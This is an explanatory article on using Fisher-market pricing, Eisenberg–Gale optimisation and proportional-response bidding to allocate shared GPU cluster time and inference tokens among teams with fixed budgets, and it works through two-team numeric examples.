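# Fisher markets for sharing AI compute: allocating chips and tokens among users with fixed budgets

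## Shared clusters, fixed budgets and market-clearing prices

A Fisher market is an economic model in which buyers with fixed budgets compete for goods in fixed supply. Buyers can spend their budgets only on these goods. Prices settle at levels where all the goods are sold when each buyer chooses what it likes best within its budget. Computer scientists have begun to apply the model to clusters of AI accelerators, the specialised chips (mostly graphics processors, or GPUs) that train and run AI models.

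An organisation that owns chips many people want needs a way to share them. Ai2, a non-profit AI research institute, has thousands of Nvidia GPUs for about 150 researchers. Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* (October 2026) reports that outstanding requests at any moment are for two to three times as many GPUs as are available. Researchers lose little by leaving a request in the queue, so the figure probably overstates what they would buy if GPUs had a price. At larger companies, executives have had to step in personally to settle which projects get computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* (2026). Some startups, however, rented more servers than they turned out to need, according to brokers in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. But in a busy cluster, several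 teams, or AI agents (programs that use a language model to work through tasks on their own) acting for them, typically request more in total than the cluster can supply.

### What a cluster has to share

The basic good is the chip-hour, the use of one accelerator for one hour. Economists treat an hour on a new chip in one place and an hour on an old chip in another as different goods, and a provider may have many kinds. Ai2 runs three models of Nvidia GPU, and *Quota Marketplace* (Sivan, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google fleet with several generations of chips spread over more than a hundred data centres. Chip-hours also cannot be stored. In *Shockwave* (2022), a scheduler built on a version of the Fisher market, the cluster sells its chips anew in each round, which might last two minutes, and a job cannot carry what it bought in one round into the next.

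A training job feeds data to a model in batches and adjusts the model's internal numbers after each one, often on hundreds or thousands of chips working in step for days or weeks. Because the job can save its progress and resume later, it tolerates interruption much better than live service does.

Inference, also called serving, means running a finished model to answer requests. It is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Chips process many of a request's input tokens at once but generate output tokens one at a time, each with another pass through the model. Output therefore takes more chip time per token, and providers usually charge more for it. A team that pays for inference by the token is buying two goods, input tokens and output tokens, and doesn't deal with chips, although the same kinds of accelerator do the work. Its demand rises and falls with its customers' use.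 At Google, production teams kept spare chips for sudden surges in traffic, and these were mostly idle the rest of the time.

Both kinds of work also need ordinary processors, memory and network capacity. A market could price all of these, but Google's internal market prices only the accelerators, which are the bottleneck, and allocates the rest in proportion to them.

### Quotas, queues, priorities and fair shares

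The oldest method is the fixed quota, which gives each team its own slice of the cluster, usually for a quarter or half a year. Teams' needs can change a lot in that time. When Ai2 gave important projects their own GPUs, the chips sat idle between bursts of work while other teams waited. Requiring high utilisation does not help much. Ai2 recounts a case from a 2011 paper by Ghodsi and colleagues in which a search company gave dedicated machines only to users who could guarantee high utilisation, and users responded by adding infinite loops to their code.

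A queue runs jobs in order of arrival, regardless of what each job is worth or how long its owner can wait. A ten-minute debugging run may have to wait for a week-long training run to finish. Researchers at Ai2 who could not start debugging jobs quickly enough worked around the delay by running empty jobs to hold GPUs.

Priority tiers sort the queue by importance, but users can claim that their jobs are important without giving anything up. At Ai2, every scheduled job was eventually labeled HIGH, and lower-priority jobs got no GPU time.

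The standard fair-share rule, max-min fairness, raises the smallest share as far as possible without giving anyone more than they asked for. Its efficiency guarantee assumes that each user's demand stays constant over time, which Sivan and colleagues consider unrealistic for most real systems. Schemes that allocate chip-hours handle changing demand by letting each team choose when to use its allowance, but they don't account for the fact that an hour may be worth far more on one day than on another.

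Sivan and colleagues show what is lost when a scheduler knows only how many chips each team wants, using an example with two teams, two chips and two rounds. Both teams ask for both chips in both rounds, but the first team's urgent work is in round one and the second team's is in round two. The scheduler splits each round evenly, so each team gets one chip when it matters and one when it hardly does. If each team had taken both chips in its own urgent round, each would have got almost twice as much value. The example is tiny and assumes that teams report their wishes honestly, but the lack of information about urgency is a real problem. Ai2 has now replaced its priorities with budgets of GPU time, which also count hours without a changing price.

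Prices improve on the even split. Suppose each team gets two credits, which are units of budget that work only inside the cluster, and each chip costs one credit per round. Each team spends both credits in its urgent round, which produces the better allocation without anyone having to rank the two projects.

### The Fisher market

In a Fisher market, a seller offers fixed amounts of several divisible goods, and each user has a fixed budget. All users face the same prices, and each picks the bundle it likes best within its budget. On a cluster, the scheduler is the seller, and teams or jobs are the buyers. In *Shockwave*, a job's budget reflects its priority. *Stochastic Online Fisher Markets* (Jalota and Ye, 2023) has a central planner set the prices and describes the budgets as artificial currency.

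In symbols, user $i$ has a budget $B_i$, and good $j$ has a supply $s_j$ and a price $p_j$. The amount of good $j$ that user $i$ buys is $x_{ij}$, and $u_i(x_i)$ measures how much user $i$ gains from its whole bundle $x_i$. Prices and bundles form an equilibrium when two conditions hold. First, every user has the best bundle that its budget can buy:

$$x_i \ \text{maximises}\ u_i(x_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j p_j x_{ij} \le B_i, \quad x_{ij} \ge 0.$$

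Second, the market clears:

$$\sum_i x_{ij} \le s_j \ \text{for every good } j, \quad \text{with equality whenever } p_j > 0.$$

Chen and Teng (2009) state the conditions in this form in *Spending is not Easier than Trading*. The clause about positive prices covers goods with too little demand. If users together cannot use all the hours on an obsolete chip, some hours may go unsold, but then the price of an hour on that chip must be zero.

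The first condition does not include supply, so in *Fair Allocation Without Trade* (2012) each user chooses its best bundle without considering how much of each resource exists. If total requests exceed supply, prices rise until the requests fit. Prices at which they fit are called market-clearing prices.

A hypothetical cluster illustrates the two conditions. It has 600 chip-hours a day on new chips and 600 on old ones, shared by two teams with 900 credits each. Team A trains a large model and gets four times as much done in an hour on a new chip as on an old one. Team B runs small experiments and gets one and a half times as much done on a new chip.

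Suppose both kinds of chip cost 1.5 credits an hour. Both teams then want to spend everything on new chips, so they demand 1,200 hours when only 600 are available, and nobody wants the old chips. The price of new chips therefore has to rise and the price of old ones has to fall. At 1.8 credits for new chips and 1.2 for old, Team A still does best with new chips and buys 500 hours. Team B now gets the same amount of work per credit from either kind, so it is willing to buy the other 100 new hours for 180 credits and all 600 old hours for 720. Both conditions hold at these prices. With a fixed quota of half of each kind, Team B would get the same amount of work done as it does here, but Team A would get a quarter less done.

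### What a budget can and cannot do

The budget is a user's only source of purchasing power. A team has no chips of its own to trade, so higher prices never make it richer, and it cannot borrow against next month's budget. It cannot take credits out either. *Solving the Arctic Product-Mix Auction* (Baldwin, Klemperer and Lock, 2026) uses a definition in which buyers place no value on unused budget, so leftover credits are worth nothing to the team. Only relative budgets therefore matter. If an administrator doubles everyone's credits, the old allocation remains an equilibrium at doubled prices.

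In the exchange economy of Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu, a more general model than the Fisher market, each trader starts with goods and can spend only what those goods sell for. Chen and Teng treat the Fisher market as the special case in which one trader holds all the goods and wants only money, while the others hold money that they don't value in itself.

An ordinary cash purchase also differs because unspent money keeps its face value, so a buyer takes only what is worth more to it than the price. Economists call such preferences quasi-linear. A cash buyer can often get more supply as well. *BOA Constrictor* (2026) describes a scheduler for GPUs rented in the cloud, where the cluster grows and shrinks with the work. The number of GPUs a job gets there depends on the customer's budget and on how well the job speeds up with more chips, but not on the other jobs running at the time, which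 always affect a job's share in a cluster of fixed size.

### Fisher's machine and its assumptions

Irving Fisher set out the model in his 1891 Yale doctoral thesis, *Mathematical Investigations in the Theory of Value and Prices*. The thesis also included a design for a hydraulic machine, a tank of linked floating cisterns in which the water comes to rest at the equilibrium. Brainard and Scarf simulated the machine in *How to Compute Equilibrium Prices in 1891* (2000) and found that it reaches equilibrium prices, and that it can reach more than one equilibrium where several exist.

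Money in Fisher's model was close to a cluster credit, because he used it "solely as a measure of value" and did not count it as a commodity. When incomes are equal, people consume different things only because their tastes differ, a case economists now call competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. He found that when one person's income rises, that person consumes more, most prices rise, and the others consume less.

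When an administrator mints more credits for one team, the supply of chip-hours stays the same. If that team gets more chip-hours, the other teams get fewer, because prices rise while their budgets stay fixed. Sivan and colleagues call credits "not zero-sum" because the administrator can mint more for one team without deciding which other team must give up chips. That is true of the credits themselves, and it spares the administrator a good deal of negotiation.

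Fisher explicitly assumed a market so large that no one person consciously influences prices, and people whose tastes stay the same for the period. He also assumed that each further unit of a good is worth less than the one before, and that goods can be divided without limit, though he acknowledged in an appendix to his thesis that real goods cannot be. He began with goods whose usefulness did not depend on one another. Later theory relaxes this assumption, and Chen and Teng discuss markets where each buyer needs goods in fixed proportions, as a job may need chips and memory together.

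AI work strains most of the listed assumptions. A team that starts a run on a thousand chips may move the price by itself. At Google, a job that asks for 64 chips often needs them in one connected 4×4×4 block, and 40 scattered chips may be of no use to it. Half of a training run can be worth much less than half as much as the finished model. A team that has answered all its customers' requests may have no use for more output tokens, even free ones. Preferences also change over time, as when researchers want twice as many chips in the weeks before a conference deadline.

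These examples don't show how common such cases are, or how far an allocation goes wrong when they occur. The model may describe the choice quite well for jobs that can shrink, wait or move to an older chip. The evidence has to show whether AI users' preferences mostly fit the theory's assumption that a little more compute is always worth something and a little less is only a little worse.

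## Theory: how budgets turn into prices and shares

### One good

Suppose a cluster has one kind of chip and sells $s$ hours of it, once. Leftover credits are worthless, so every user that can still make use of another hour spends its whole budget, and user $i$ buys $B_i/p$ hours at price $p$. Total purchases equal the supply only when $p = \sum_k B_k / s$. At that price each user gets

$$x_i = s\,\frac{B_i}{\sum_k B_k}.$$

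A user with a tenth of the credits gets a tenth of the hours, whatever its needs. The derivation's only assumption about utility is that more hours are always better, so the result doesn't depend on the curvature of utility (how quickly extra hours lose their value).

Suppose two teams with 100 credits each share 100 hours of compute. One team gets $10\sqrt{x}$ units of work from $x$ hours, so each additional hour adds less. The other gets $x$ units. The market gives each team 50 hours, and together they do about 121 units of work. A split of 25 and 75 would yield 125, but the first team's output would drop from about 71 units to 50. With a single good, every complete division is Pareto efficient, meaning that nobody can gain without someone else losing. The market split is therefore Pareto efficient, but a quota proportional to budgets would produce the same split.

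Other rules for a one-off division have a similar problem. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (Elokda, Censi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with priority lanes on a motorway. If stated urgency decided who got in, all drivers would claim the highest, just as every job at Ai2 ended up labelled HIGH. For the general case in which users have no money to pay with, Elokda and colleagues cite a 1980 theorem by Aanund Hylland. Any rule that never rewards lying and never passes up an improvement that everyone would accept amounts to picking a user at random and granting that user's favourite outcome. They propose repeating the allocation and giving drivers a budget that spans the repetitions. A driver who bids for the fast lane today has less to bid with tomorrow, so they have a reason to hold back on days when the trip can wait.

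A Fisher market can improve on a fixed split only when there are several goods or periods and users disagree about the relative value of those goods or periods. Repetition turns one good into several, because an hour this week and an hour next week are different goods with different prices. Both teams gained in Sivan and colleagues' two-round example because their urgent rounds differed. If every team gets exactly twice as much done on a new chip as on an old one, the price of new chips settles at twice the price of old ones. Each team then does equally well with any bundle that uses up its budget, including its proportional slice of the cluster, so no team gains over a fixed split.

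### The Eisenberg–Gale program

With several goods, the prices and shares are harder to find, since each user's choice depends on all the prices. In 1959 Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale found a way to get them from a single optimisation problem:

$$\max_{x \ge 0} \ \sum_i B_i \log u_i(x_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_{ij} \le s_j \ \text{ for every good } j.$$

This is a convex program, so any local optimum is also a global one and standard methods solve it reliably. Its objective is the logarithm of the Nash welfare, the product of all users' utilities, each raised to the power of that user's budget. The name comes from John Nash, who showed in 1950 that maximising such a product is the only solution to a bargaining problem that satisfies a short list of natural requirements, as Garg, Tao and Végh (2024) recount in *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare*.

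One of those requirements, that the units of utility should not matter, is useful on a cluster because the operator never has to decide how many protein simulations equal one language-model run. The program meets it because multiplying a team's utility by a constant only adds a constant to the objective. The logarithm also makes the program count percentage gains, weighted by budget. A 1 per cent gain for a team with 200 credits counts as much as a 2 per cent gain for a team with 100.

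No prices appear in the program, but its optimality conditions supply them. Suppose that utility is linear, $u_i = \sum_j v_{ij} x_{ij}$, where $v_{ij}$ is the work that user $i$ gets done in an hour on chip $j$. Attach a multiplier $p_j$ to each supply limit. The multiplier measures how fast the best achievable objective would rise if the cluster had slightly more of good $j$. At the optimum,

$$\frac{B_i v_{ij}}{u_i} \le p_j, \ \text{ with equality if } x_{ij} > 0, \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_i x_{ij} = s_j \ \text{ if } p_j > 0.$$

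The left-hand side of the inequality is how much the objective increases per extra hour of good $j$ given to user $i$. If it exceeded $p_j$ for some user, moving hours to that user would improve the objective, so the solution would not be optimal. *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations* (2017) gives the conditions in this form.

Three short steps turn them into a market. Dividing through gives

$$\frac{v_{ij}}{p_j} \le \frac{u_i}{B_i}, \ \text{ with equality if } x_{ij} > 0.$$

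The left-hand side is now work per credit, so the user spends only on the goods with the highest rate, which is $u_i/B_i$. Multiplying the equality by $p_j x_{ij}$ and summing over the goods gives $\sum_j p_j x_{ij} = B_i$, so the user spends exactly its budget. Any bundle that costs at most $B_i$ yields at most $u_i/B_i$ units of work per credit, and so at most $u_i$ in total. Each user thus has the best bundle its budget can buy, and every good with a positive price sells out. These are the two conditions of a Fisher equilibrium, with the multipliers as prices.

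Cole, Devanur and colleagues (2016) derive the same prices in *Convex Program Duality, Fisher Markets, and Nash Social Welfare* from the dual program, in which the prices are the unknowns. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) show in *PDHCG* that, with linear utilities, equilibrium prices and each user's utility are unique as long as every user values some good and every good has a user who values it. Several allocations may still produce those prices and utilities.

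### Two teams and two kinds of chip

A cluster has 100 hours on new chips and 100 on old ones, and Teams A and B hold 100 credits each. One unit of work is what a team gets done in an hour on an old chip. A new chip does 2 units an hour for Team A and 4 for Team B.

Team A buys both kinds of chip, even though Team B has the stronger preference for new ones. If Team B bought all the new chips and Team A bought all the old ones, each kind would cost 1 credit an hour. At those prices, Team A would get 2 units per credit from new chips and 1 from old ones, so it would want new chips instead. The price of new chips has to rise until a new hour costs exactly twice as much as an old one, when Team A is willing to buy both kinds. The two teams spend 200 credits on 100 hours of each kind, so the two prices must add up to 2. A new hour therefore costs 4/3 credits and an old hour costs 2/3.

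Team B gets 3 units of work per credit from new chips and 1.5 from old ones, so it spends its whole budget on new chips and gets 75 hours, or 300 units. Team A gets 1.5 units per credit from either kind. It buys the remaining 25 new hours for 33⅓ credits and all 100 old hours for 66⅔, and does 50 + 100 = 150 units of work. These prices satisfy the optimality conditions. For Team A, $B_i v_{ij}/u_i$ equals the price of both kinds: 100 × 2/150 = 4/3 for new chips and 100 × 1/150 = 2/3 for old ones. For Team B, it equals the price of new chips, 100 × 4/300 = 4/3, but is 1/3 for old chips, which is below their price, so Team B buys none.

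| Allocation | Team A: new, old hours | Team A: work | Team B: new, old hours | Team B: work | Total work | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split | 50, 50 | 150 | 50, 50 | 250 | 400 | 37,500 |
| Equilibrium | 25, 100 | 150 | 75, 0 | 300 | 450 | 45,000 |
| Maximum total output | 0, 100 | 100 | 100, 0 | 400 | 500 | 40,000 |

The equilibrium has the largest product of the two teams' outputs, as the program requires when budgets are equal. Its total output is 50 units more than the equal split's and 50 less than the maximum of 500. Old hours count the same for both teams, so the total would also be 500 if Team B had some of them. The table shows the version that gives Team A the most work, and moving to it from the equilibrium would still cut Team A's output by a third.

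Team A does 150 units of work in equilibrium, the same as with an equal split, while Team B gains 50. At equilibrium prices, Team A is indifferent between spending its credits on new or old chip-hours, so it gains nothing by trading. Team A could shift part of the gain to itself by overstating how much it prefers new chips. If credits had value outside the cluster, either team might also save some, which could change the allocation.

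Changing the budgets changes the allocation. If the administrator doubles Team B's budget to 200 credits, prices rise to 2 for new chips and 1 for old ones, and Team B buys every hour on the new chips. This allocation maximizes total output, but Team A's output falls from 150 units to 100 even though its budget has not changed.

### What the equilibrium guarantees

Equilibrium allocations are Pareto efficient. Suppose another allocation made one user better off and nobody worse off. That user's new bundle must cost more than the user's budget, or the user would have bought it already. Every other user's new bundle must cost at least that user's budget, because a cheaper bundle that was just as good would leave credits to buy something more. Together, the new bundles would then cost more than all the budgets combined. But at equilibrium prices the whole supply costs exactly as much as the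 budgets combined, so no possible allocation can cost more.

The proof assumes that a user can always benefit from spending more. The proof fails when a user is satiated, meaning that they gain nothing from more of a good. Suppose Team A needs only 50 hours, on any chip, while Team B can use only new chips. Both have 100 credits, and the cluster again has 100 hours of each kind. If new chips cost 2 credits and old ones are free, Team A may take 50 new hours, since either kind suits it equally well. Team B buys the other 50. Both teams have a best affordable bundle and the new chips sell out, so this is an equilibrium. Yet Team B could have had all 100 new hours if Team A had taken old ones. Garg and colleagues describe the standard repair, a "thrifty" equilibrium, in which each user takes the cheapest of its best bundles. Such an equilibrium always exists and is Pareto efficient. Here Team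 A takes free old hours, and Team B buys all the new ones at 1 credit each.

The sharing incentive is the guarantee that each user does at least as well as with its own fixed slice of the cluster. A user with a fraction $B_i/\sum_k B_k$ of the credits can afford the same fraction of every good, because the whole supply costs no more than all the budgets combined. Since the user could have bought that slice, the bundle it chose must be at least as good. This proof works without diminishing returns or insatiable users, but only if each user's slice matches its share of the credits. If Team B had brought all the new chips to the shared cluster and Team A all the old ones, equal budgets would cut Team B from 400 units to 300, and Team B would do better to leave.

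When budgets are equal, the allocation is envy-free, meaning that no user prefers another's bundle to its own, because everyone faces the same prices and could have bought any other user's bundle. In the example, Team A would get 150 units from Team B's 75 new hours, the same as from its own bundle, and Team B would get 200 from Team A's bundle, compared with 300 from its own. If the hours were allocated to maximize total output, Team A would envy Team B, whose 100 new hours would double Team A's output. The proof of envy-freeness doesn't hold for unequal budgets, because a user's budget may not cover a richer user's bundle.

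All three proofs also rely on Fisher's assumption that no user influences prices. A team large enough to influence them may do better by buying less than it wants, and none of the guarantees covers that case.

### Which preferences the program covers

The derivation above used linear utility, but the same steps work for any utility that is homogeneous of degree one, meaning that doubling a bundle doubles its value. For these functions, a user's marginal utilities, each multiplied by the amount of that good the user holds, add up to the user's total utility. Marginal utilities can therefore replace the fixed values $v_{ij}$, and each user again spends exactly its budget. Eisenberg extended the result to this class in 1961.

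Several utility functions in this class plausibly describe AI users. Linear utility suits a team that can run its jobs on any kind of chip, though at different speeds. Fixed-proportion utility, $u_i = \min_j x_{ij}/a_{ij}$, suits an inference customer whose requests always contain four input tokens for each output token. Cobb–Douglas utility, $u_i = \prod_j x_{ij}^{a_{ij}}$ with exponents that add up to 1, describes a user that spends the same fraction $a_{ij}$ of its budget on good $j$ at any price. If every user has this utility, the price of a good is the credits users spend on it divided by its supply, $p_j = \sum_i a_{ij} B_i / s_j$.

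These users all buy a mix of goods that depends on prices and not on the size of their budget. If one of them gets twice the credits at the same prices, it buys twice as much of everything. A team behaves differently if it needs 20 hours on new chips for a service its customers are waiting on and is happy with old chips for the rest of its work.

The program can handle diminishing returns if a team's preference can be restated so that doubling a bundle doubles its value. In the one-good case, a team that gets $10\sqrt{x}$ units of work from $x$ hours of chip time ranks all amounts in the same order as a team that gets $x$ units, so the market treats the two alike. The program's result, however, depends on the numbers entered. If the operator enters $10\sqrt{x}$ for one team and $x$ for the other, the program gives the first team 33⅓ hours instead of the market's 50. Entering $x$ for both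 teams corrects this. The preference of the team with the customer-facing service cannot be restated this way.

### What is lost for other concave preferences

For general concave utilities, where each extra unit is worth no more than the one before, the program is still convex and a computer can solve it. The solution is no longer an equilibrium, because some users are left with unspent budget. In the uncorrected one-good case, the multiplier is 1.5 credits an hour, so the first team's 33⅓ hours cost 50 credits, and the team would want to spend its other 50 on more hours. It also gets only about 58 units, compared with about 71 from a fixed half of the cluster, so the sharing incentive fails.

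Garg and colleagues prove that, at the program's prices, each user gets at least half of the utility that its full budget could buy, for any concave utility function. Let $y$ be the user's bundle and $z$ any bundle that it can afford. Concavity means that $u_i(z)$ is at most $u_i(y)$ plus the change from $y$ to $z$ valued at the marginal utilities in $y$. Under the optimality conditions, $z$ valued at those marginal utilities is worth at most $u_i(y)/B_i$ per credit of its cost. Since $z$ costs at most $B_i$, the change adds at most another $u_i(y)$, so $u_i(z) \le 2u_i(y)$. With equal budgets, each user therefore values its own bundle at least half as much as anyone else's.

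A guarantee of one half gives little reassurance to a team deciding whether to give up its own chips, but it is a worst case. The first team in the one-good case gets about 71 per cent of what its budget could buy. Garg and colleagues also have a stronger result for separable concave utilities, in which a bundle's value is the sum of the values of its parts. For these utilities, the program gives each user at least half of the most it could get in any equilibrium. This matters because there may be several equilibria, and the gap between a user's best and worst can grow in proportion to the number of users. An operator that wanted a true equilibrium would have to choose among them, and so decide which users do better.

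Finding an equilibrium can be hard even when utilities look simple. Chen and Teng proved that the problem is PPAD-complete for separable piecewise-linear concave utilities. With these utilities, each good adds value separately, in straight segments that get flatter. For example, a team might get 4 units of value from each of its first 20 chip-hours and 1 unit from each after that. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, such as finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, and a PPAD-complete problem is as hard as any in the class. Most computer scientists doubt that a fast general method exists for these problems.

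*Constant Inapproximability for Fisher Markets* (Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding prices that almost clear the market is still PPAD-complete, even if demand for each good may differ from its supply by any fixed share below 1/11, about 9 per cent. The proof encodes a logic circuit as a market. Each variable becomes a good whose price is low for 0 and high for 1, and each logic gate becomes a few buyers with suitable preferences. A fast method for finding nearly market-clearing prices would therefore also find consistent values for the circuit quickly, which is already a PPAD-complete problem.

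A later paper by the same four researchers, *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2026), raises the threshold to 1/9 and shows that the problem remains hard when all budgets are equal and each user values each good at a constant rate up to a cap. This case is closer to what a cluster would use, since a scheduler might accept a request for "up to 40 hours on new chips, and up to 200 on old ones." Getting every user within some small fixed fraction of their best bundle is also hard, if an unproven conjecture about circuits with a few faulty gates is true. A fast method can achieve Garg and colleagues' one half, but it is not known how much closer to the best bundle such a method could bring everyone.

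These results describe the hardest markets of each kind, and nobody has shown that the markets on real clusters resemble circuits. Markets with few goods are also easier to solve. When the number of goods is fixed, a 2008 algorithm by Nikhil Devanur and Ravi Kannan finds an exact equilibrium in time that grows only moderately with the number of users. The algorithm suits a cluster that sells three kinds of chip at one price each, because that market has only three goods. If the cluster sells every hour of the week separately, it has 504 goods, and the algorithm's guarantee is much less useful.

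Fast methods also exist for markets where goods are gross substitutes, meaning that a higher price for one good never reduces demand for another. New and old chips can fail this condition when a user wants only a limited number of hours on new chips. Suppose a team has 100 credits, buys 40 hours on new chips first, and spends the rest on old chips at 1 credit per hour. When the price of new hours rises from 1.6 credits to 1.8, the team still buys 40 of them, but they now take 72 credits instead of 64, so it buys 28 old hours instead of 36. Garg and colleagues use a utility of the same shape to show that separable utilities can break the substitutes condition.

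### Finding the prices in rounds

Solving a central program requires every user's utility function, but an operator can instead post prices, watch demand, and raise the price of any good in short supply. Cole and colleagues show that with linear utilities this process is gradient descent (repeatedly stepping downhill) on a convex function of the prices whose lowest point is at the equilibrium prices.

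Posted prices are hard to use when utilities are linear, because a small price change can make demand jump. In the two-team example, Team A wants only old chips if new ones cost 1.34 credits and old ones 0.66, but only new chips if the prices are 1.32 and 0.68. At the exact equilibrium prices it is indifferent between the two, so prices alone do not determine that it buys 25 hours on new chips.

Proportional response avoids the jumps by having users submit bids. In every round, each user divides its whole budget into bids on the goods. The price of a good is the sum of the bids on it divided by its supply, and each user receives a share of the good in proportion to its bid. For the next round, each user divides its budget in proportion to the utility it got from each good.

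Suppose in the first round of the example, both teams bid 50 credits on each kind of chip. Both prices are 1 credit per hour, and each team gets 50 hours of each kind. Team A does 100 units of work on new chips and 50 on old ones, so two thirds of its work comes from new chips. Team B does 200 and 50, so four fifths of its work comes from new chips.

In the second round, Team A therefore bids 66.7 credits on new chips and 33.3 on old ones, and Team B bids 80 and 20. New chips receive 146.7 credits in total and cost about 1.47 credits an hour, while old ones cost 0.53. Team A gets 45.5 new hours and 62.5 old ones, which yield 153.4 units. Team B gets 54.5 and 37.5, which yield 255.7. Both teams already get more units than they would from the equal split.

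Team B then keeps moving credits into new chips, while Team A moves back toward old ones because new chips have become expensive. By the tenth round, the prices are 1.35 for new chips and 0.65 for old ones. Team A has about 26 new hours and 99 old ones, close to its equilibrium allocation of 25 and 100, and its small gain from the early rounds has almost disappeared.

Each user needs to know only its own results, and every good sells out in every round. Earlier convergence proofs covered linear and some other homogeneous utilities. Cheung, Cole and Tao (2025), in *Proportional Response Dynamics in Gross Substitutes Markets*, generalise the rule and prove that it also reaches equilibrium for gross-substitutes utilities. Their result does not cover markets like the capped ones above.

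The rounds may be a calculation that runs before anyone gets a chip, or they may be real periods. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2024) study real periods in *Robustness of Online Proportional Response in Stochastic Online Fisher Markets*. The same goods go on sale in each period, but their value to users fluctuates at random. When the fluctuations follow a fixed pattern, the total shortfall from the best achievable value of a fairness objective closely related to Nash welfare stays below a fixed bound, however many periods pass. Each user has the same budget in every period and spends all of it on that period's goods, so a team cannot save for a deadline. If a cluster run this way sold only one kind of chip, every team would get a share of the chips equal to its share of the total budget in each period, and the market would again do no better than a quota.

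### How large a market a computer can solve

For linear utilities, size is no longer a serious obstacle. Liu and colleagues solve the Eisenberg–Gale program on a single Nvidia H100 GPU by updating prices and allocations in turn. Their largest random market had 10 million buyers and 4,000 goods, with each buyer interested in about 1 per cent of the goods, and took 590 seconds to solve to a relative error below one part in 10,000. They also built a market of 2.56 million users and about 27,000 products from a month of browsing records at the Chinese retailer JD.com, using clicks as a stand-in for utility and drawing budgets at random. That market took 1,223 seconds, longer than the much bigger random one, which suggests that real preferences can be harder to solve for than random ones.

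*GPU-Accelerated Conic Quadratic Programming with Local Linear Convergence under Strict Complementarity* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) solves markets of up to 10 million buyers in which unspent money keeps its value. The largest took 232 seconds on one GPU and 34 seconds on eight. None of the six other solvers in the comparison finished it within the time and memory limits.

A cluster's market is usually far smaller. Liu and colleagues' solver needed 3.6 seconds for 10,000 buyers and 4,000 goods, which fits easily into a two-minute scheduling round. The solver still needs each user's value for every good they might buy. On a cluster, those values are the speeds of the user's jobs on different chips, some of which the jobs may never have run on.

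## Theory: what unspent budget is worth

In the Eisenberg–Gale program, a leftover credit has no value. A startup that rents chips with its own cash is a quasi-linear user, because it can spend any dollar it keeps on salaries. This difference changes prices and can change who gets the chips.

### Two ways to spend a budget

A Fisher user buys the best bundle that its budget can pay for. Murray, Kroer and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Market Equilibria with Uncertain Preferences*, compare this user with a quasi-linear one, who can also hold back an amount of money $r_i$ that counts at face value:

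$$\max_{x_i,\, r_i \ge 0} \ u_i(x_i) + r_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_j p_j x_{ij} + r_i \le B_i.$$

Adding $r_i$ to $u_i$ makes sense only if both are in the same unit, so a quasi-linear user has to put a money value on its work. Let $v_{ij}$ be the dollar value to user $i$ of an hour on chip $j$. Both kinds of user look for the chip with the highest ratio of value to price, $v_{ij}/p_j$. The Fisher user spends its whole budget there, however low the ratio is. The quasi-linear user spends everything if the best ratio is above 1 and nothing if it is below 1. At exactly 1, it doesn't care how much it spends.

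In a standard Fisher market, only relative budgets matter. With quasi-linear users, the absolute size of budgets matters too, because a user with twice the cash may keep the extra.

### The program with retained money

For quasi-linear users with linear values, Cole and colleagues give a modified Eisenberg–Gale program:

$$\max_{x,\, r \ge 0} \ \sum_i \left( B_i \log u_i - r_i \right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad u_i \le \sum_j v_{ij} x_{ij} + r_i, \quad \sum_i x_{ij} \le s_j.$$

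Here $u_i$ includes the money that the user keeps, and the objective charges one unit for each dollar kept. Write $\beta_i = B_i/u_i$. The optimality conditions are

$$\beta_i v_{ij} \le p_j, \ \text{ with equality if } x_{ij} > 0, \qquad \text{and} \qquad \beta_i \le 1, \ \text{ with equality if } r_i > 0.$$

Multiplying the first equality by $x_{ij}$ and summing over the goods shows that user $i$ spends $\beta_i(u_i - r_i) = B_i - \beta_i r_i$. Since $\beta_i$ is 1 whenever $r_i$ is positive, the spending equals $B_i - r_i$, so $r_i$ is the money user $i$ has left over.

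Murray and colleagues read $\beta_i$ as a bidding factor. Each user multiplies all its values by $\beta_i$ and bids the results, and each good goes to the highest bidder at the price bid. Because $\beta_i$ cannot exceed 1, nobody pays more for an hour than it is worth to them. The ordinary Eisenberg–Gale program has the same conditions without this ceiling, so a Fisher user's factor can exceed 1. Murray and colleagues use a 2007 proof by Chen, Ye and Zhang that the modified program also works for any concave utility for which doubling a bundle doubles its value.

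### Two teams paying in dollars

The earlier cluster has 100 hours on each kind of chip. An hour on a new chip yields 2 units of work for Team A and 4 for Team B, and an hour on an old chip yields 1 for either. Now a unit of work is worth \$0.50 to Team A and \$1 to Team B. Each team has \$100 and can keep what it doesn't spend.

New chips then cost \$1 an hour and old ones \$0.50. Team B gets \$4 of work per dollar from new chips and \$2 from old ones, so it buys all 100 new hours. Team A gets \$1 of work per dollar from either kind, so it is indifferent between buying hours and keeping its money. It buys the 100 old hours for \$50 and keeps the other \$50. No other prices clear the market. If new hours cost more than \$1, Team A would not buy any and Team B could not afford all of them.

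| Allocation | Price: new, old | Team A: new, old hours | Team A: work | Team B: new, old hours | Team B: work | Total work | Dollar value of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credits, leftovers worthless | 1.33, 0.67 | 25, 100 | 150 | 75, 0 | 300 | 450 | \$375 |
| Cash, leftovers kept | \$1.00, \$0.50 | 0, 100 | 100 | 100, 0 | 400 | 500 | \$450 |
| Each hour to whoever values it most | – | 0, 0 | 0 | 100, 100 | 500 | 500 | \$500 |

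With credits, Team A's bidding factor is 4/3. It pays 1.33 credits for a new hour worth \$1 to it because the credits have no other use. Team B has to match that price, so it can afford only 75 hours. When leftover credits are worthless, users with little to gain bid as hard as everyone else, which raises the prices that users with more to gain have to pay.

The credit allocation is Pareto efficient only if teams cannot pay each other cash for hours. Team A's 25 new hours are worth \$1 each to Team A and \$4 each to Team B, so both teams would gain if Team B bought them at \$2 each.

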